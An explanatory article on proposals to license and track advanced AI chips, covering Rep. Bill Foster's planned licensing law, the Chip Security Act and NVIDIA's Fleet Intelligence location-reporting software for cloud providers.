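Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further than the Act does. According to Infobae, which draws on his interview with MIT Technology Review, the Act would reveal where chips are but could not disable those that smugglers had diverted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Under the Act, an exporter or the government might discover such a shipment, but the chips would keep working.

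Foster says he will propose a law next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it connects. His proposal would apparently prevent the use of a chip that fails its check, whereas the Chip Security Act would lead to a report. He has not yet introduced a bill, so it is unclear who would issue the licences, how long they would last, and whether they would apply to chips in the United States.

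Checking a chip's licence only at startup could work quite well against smuggling, because smugglers have to switch a chip off to move it, and it would need to pass the check again at its new site. The issuer would still need to know that the chip had moved, perhaps from a location check during startup. As with a key broker, an outage would affect only machines starting up.

A check at startup would do much less to control what an operator trains, because a chip could run for months after passing it. A licence that expired while the chip was running would prevent this, but would also give the issuer the power to stop a working cluster. A bill would have to specify which of the two it requires before anyone could judge how strong NVIDIA's objections to it are.

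Foster also told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him, though never in writing, that the company could comply with the Chip Security Act. NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill's requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Even if Foster is right, a company that can report a chip's location may not be able to build a licensing system that resists a determined smuggler.

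### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could produce the kind of reports the Act provides for. It introduced the optional software for data-center operators in December 2025. According to TRT World, the customer installs a program that monitors the health, integrity and inventory of its GPUs. The program uses the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and estimates their location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. Infobae reports that NVIDIA told Reuters the tool could show which country a chip was in.

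On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes these providers as companies that specialize in AI computing. The software will verify which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues give about the same number for a single frontier developer's training system, so most of the world's AI chips are probably still not covered.

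The announcement weakens the distinction NVIDIA drew in 2025, because the software is no longer optional for these providers. It still isn't a hardware control, and nobody has described it as a way to stop a GPU.

It is also unclear what happens after a failed or missing report. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for providers that fail to comply. An automatic halt would contradict the company's public position, so the chips presumably keep running. NVIDIA could still refuse to sell the provider more GPUs, stop supporting the ones it has, or refer the matter to the Commerce Department.

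A provider that wanted to hide a diversion could stop the program and blame a fault. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. An inspector can clear a provider whose software has failed by finding the right GPUs in their racks. Empty racks would be much stronger evidence of diversion than a missing report.
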